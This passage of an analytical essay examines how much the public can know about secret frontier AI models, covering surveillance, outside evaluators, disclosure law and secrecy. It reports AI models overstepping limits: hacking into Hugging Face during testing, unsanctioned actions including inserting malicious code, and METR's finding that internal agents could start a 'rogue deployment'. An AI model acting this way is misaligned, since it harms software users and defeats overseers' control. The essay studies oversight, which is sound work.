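That belief is the weakest step in the argument. China's government does not appear to be racing to superintelligence yet, so announcing an American AGI might well change its plans. Its spies might also discover that a project exists without learning how well it works. The companies have also been more open so far than Kokotajlo's prediction suggests, since Anthropic revealed Model 2 when it could have said nothing. But neither Anthropic nor OpenAI says it has AGI, and a company that had it would have much stronger reasons to stay silent.

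Kokotajlo wants AI companies to report the best scores of their internal models, publish their reasons for thinking those models safe, and give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to any model still in internal use. He does not want them to publish the models' weights. He thinks his proposal would put 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower into checking the models. The outside access would also create thousands of accounts that spies could try to steal.

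### The case for secrecy

Preventing theft is the most practical reason for secrecy. Anyone with unrestricted access to a frontier model's weights could copy them. A leading state could have more than 1,000 hackers, according to AI Frontiers. They could recruit employees, tamper with hardware before delivery, or study a building's power use and electromagnetic emissions for clues about the model inside.

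Releasing a model makes it easier to copy, because rivals can train on its outputs. Researchers have also recovered parts of an OpenAI model just by sending it queries. Sella Nevo, who led a RAND study of AI security, told AI Frontiers that there is no reliable way to stop attackers from extracting the weights of a model connected to the internet. Keeping a developer's best model internal therefore slows foreign imitators, though it also makes customers wait. But Nevo also said that only the small groups that work directly with the weights need the strictest isolation. A company could therefore protect the weights and still tell the public what the model can do.

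The risk of misuse is also a better reason to restrict access to a model than to hide its existence. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview publicly but restricted who could use it. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported in September that OpenAI similarly planned to release its Astra model broadly but limit its strongest cyber capabilities to trusted testers at first. Hiding a model's existence makes more sense if just knowing that something is possible would help others do it, as the bombing of Hiroshima helped other countries develop atomic bombs by showing that they worked.

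An announcement might also provoke a rival into sabotage or a crash programme. In the racing model by Armstrong and colleagues, teams that knew one another's capabilities took greater risks than teams that knew nothing. This is a good argument for secrecy only if the secret is kept. If the Chinese government learned of a hidden American project from its spies, it would have more reason to suspect a surprise attack than if it had read about the project in a published report.

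### What outsiders can still observe

A frontier AI project leaves physical traces. A site with 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draws roughly 150 megawatts, enough for more than 100,000 American homes. Its cooling equipment and power lines are visible in satellite images, and the local utility has to plan for it years ahead. These traces are reliable evidence of how much computing power exists, but they reveal little about how it is used. A company could move a fifth of its chips from serving customers to training a secret model without changing anything visible in satellite images.

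The public can learn less from chip purchases and budgets. Nvidia publishes its total sales, but 100,000 chips would be under 2% of the 5.9 million that Epoch AI expects it to make in 2026, so a secret order of that size could easily go unnoticed. US intelligence agencies and military intelligence together requested about $115 billion for fiscal 2026, presumably nearly all for existing work. That is less than a fifth of what the four largest American builders planned to spend in 2026. The government would struggle to secretly outbuild those companies using its intelligence budget, though these totals exclude other classified programmes.

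If a government moved a few hundred AI researchers to one remote site for a secret project in peacetime, their departure would be conspicuous. The disappearance of physicists in 1943 attracted little attention because so many scientists had gone into war work of some kind. But a government would not have to move the researchers if it put the project inside an existing company.

Flerov could infer secret fission research from missing papers in 1942 because physicists had recently been publishing them. Silence from AI companies is weaker evidence because they have had commercial reasons for it for years. OpenAI cited competition and safety when it left GPT-4's size, hardware and training method out of the model's technical report in March 2023. It would be stronger evidence if a company stopped publishing something it used to release, for example if Anthropic ended its Risk Reports or OpenAI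 never updated its pretraining-loss record.

Leaks such as those to Mills can show that a model exists and that its makers are worried about it, but they seldom include test results. Incidents show what a model has done. During testing, unreleased OpenAI models hacked into Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) also reported that Britain's AI Security Institute had recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cyber tests, including an attempt to insert malicious code into a public software project. Incidents set a lower limit on what hidden models can do, but they provide no information about models that have behaved well or that nobody has caught.

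Companies can also be slow or unwilling to describe their failures. In 133 million chats with contractors from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic did not run the filters meant to block help with biological weapons. The public learned of this in August 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). The next month, Casar (2026), the congressman who co-sponsored the proposed ban on superintelligence, complained in a letter to Anthropic that it had not said how often its internal models had acted outside their authorised limits.

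### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators can learn far more from access to internal models than from satellite images. Between mid-February and mid-March 2026, METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, including their unedited reasoning. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment" (one that runs without human knowledge or permission), but could not make it hard to shut down.

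METR acknowledged limits to this exercise. Until a company approved the release of its information, it could withdraw without public notice. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to its conclusions, partly because its work depends on good relations with the companies.

In October Anthropic gave METR staff employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything because some information would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Anthropic had also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices, although the company can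 still require some redactions.

OpenAI announced its own programme in November, with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire (OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Six people from Apollo will spend four months there, studying models in training and in internal use. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses that they are allowed to tell the public what restrictions they worked under. Transluce's project lasts six weeks and covers OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) judged the programme much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that Sam Altman had promised. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Such a delay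 is sensible for a security flaw, but it adds to the disclosure lag.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to the company socially, and Anthropic can withdraw any powers it has. These are strong reasons not to treat METR as a regulator. METR has done better as a source of information, since its November review was less reassuring than Anthropic's public report. But it had to leave out most of its best evidence, so the public had to take its conclusions largely on trust. Campaigners at Secure AI Now want Congress to make such evaluations compulsory (*Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*).

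### What the law requires companies to disclose

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, required companies to notify the federal government when they planned to train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. The duty applied to training, so a company could not avoid it by keeping a model internal. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, calls the order the only binding federal regulation aimed specifically at frontier AI development. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

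California's SB 53, the 2025 law on safety plans, now comes closest to filling the gap. The largest developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. State law exempts these summaries from public-records requests, so only officials learn about internal models this way. Developers must publish a report only when they make a new frontier model available to others.

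| Law | Models used only inside a company | Classified work |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Confidential risk summaries to the state | Gives way where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract |
| European Union's AI Act | Mostly exempt if the use is purely internal | Exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes |
| US securities law | No general duty to announce a new model | Keeps classified information out of public filings |

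Securities law matters more now that Anthropic has listed its shares. A listed company must not mislead investors, but the Supreme Court held in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) that silence is not misleading unless the company has a duty to disclose.

None of these laws would reliably reveal a classified frontier project. The US government can classify information only if it owns, produces or controls it, so a model that a company trains with its own money is not normally classified. When the Pentagon cut back its use of Claude, OpenAI announced within hours that it would supply models for classified networks (Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026)). Most known deals of this kind are for versions of commercial models, so classification hides how the armed forces use AI more than how capable the best models are. A secret contract to train a new frontier model could also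 hide its capabilities. Outsiders can't rule out such a contract, because Trump's June memorandum has a classified annex, but the Pentagon's shortage of secure computing power makes a very large project unlikely for now.

The US government can also forbid private inventors to disclose their work, even if it did not pay for it. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, defence agencies review patent applications and can have the Patent Office issue a secrecy order. About 6,000 such orders were in force in the early 2020s. The law probably hides little frontier AI research, because it applies only when someone files a patent application, and AI companies can instead keep a training method as a trade secret.

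### Secrecy and public opposition

People can object to a data centre at a council meeting, but not to a model they have never heard of. Anthropic's staff were already using Model 2 to build other models while nobody outside the company and its confidants could object to it. Secrecy therefore lets development continue where public debate might have slowed it. If the lag between building models and disclosing them is growing, voters and legislators may think that AI is stalling and that they have plenty of time.

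Discovery of a secret project can provoke a stronger reaction, because people then object to the concealment as well as the technology. In 2018 reporters revealed that Google was secretly developing Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China. About 1,400 employees signed a protest, and Google abandoned the project. In 1978 the US government imposed a secrecy order on an encryption device invented by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, but withdrew it about two months later after public protests.

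A strong reaction may still come too late. The National Security Agency began collecting Americans' phone records in bulk in 2001, Edward Snowden exposed the practice in 2013, and Congress ended it in 2015. An AI project that could use its own models to speed up its research might need only a year of secrecy to reach its goal.

In 2026, the lag between what AI companies have built and what the public can see comes mostly from fear of misuse and commercial rivalry, not military secrecy. Companies have reason to keep the lag short, because investors and customers pay for progress they can see. A government could fund hidden work for much longer, so the lag would probably grow most if officials who feared China began to fund frontier models that nobody was allowed to sell.
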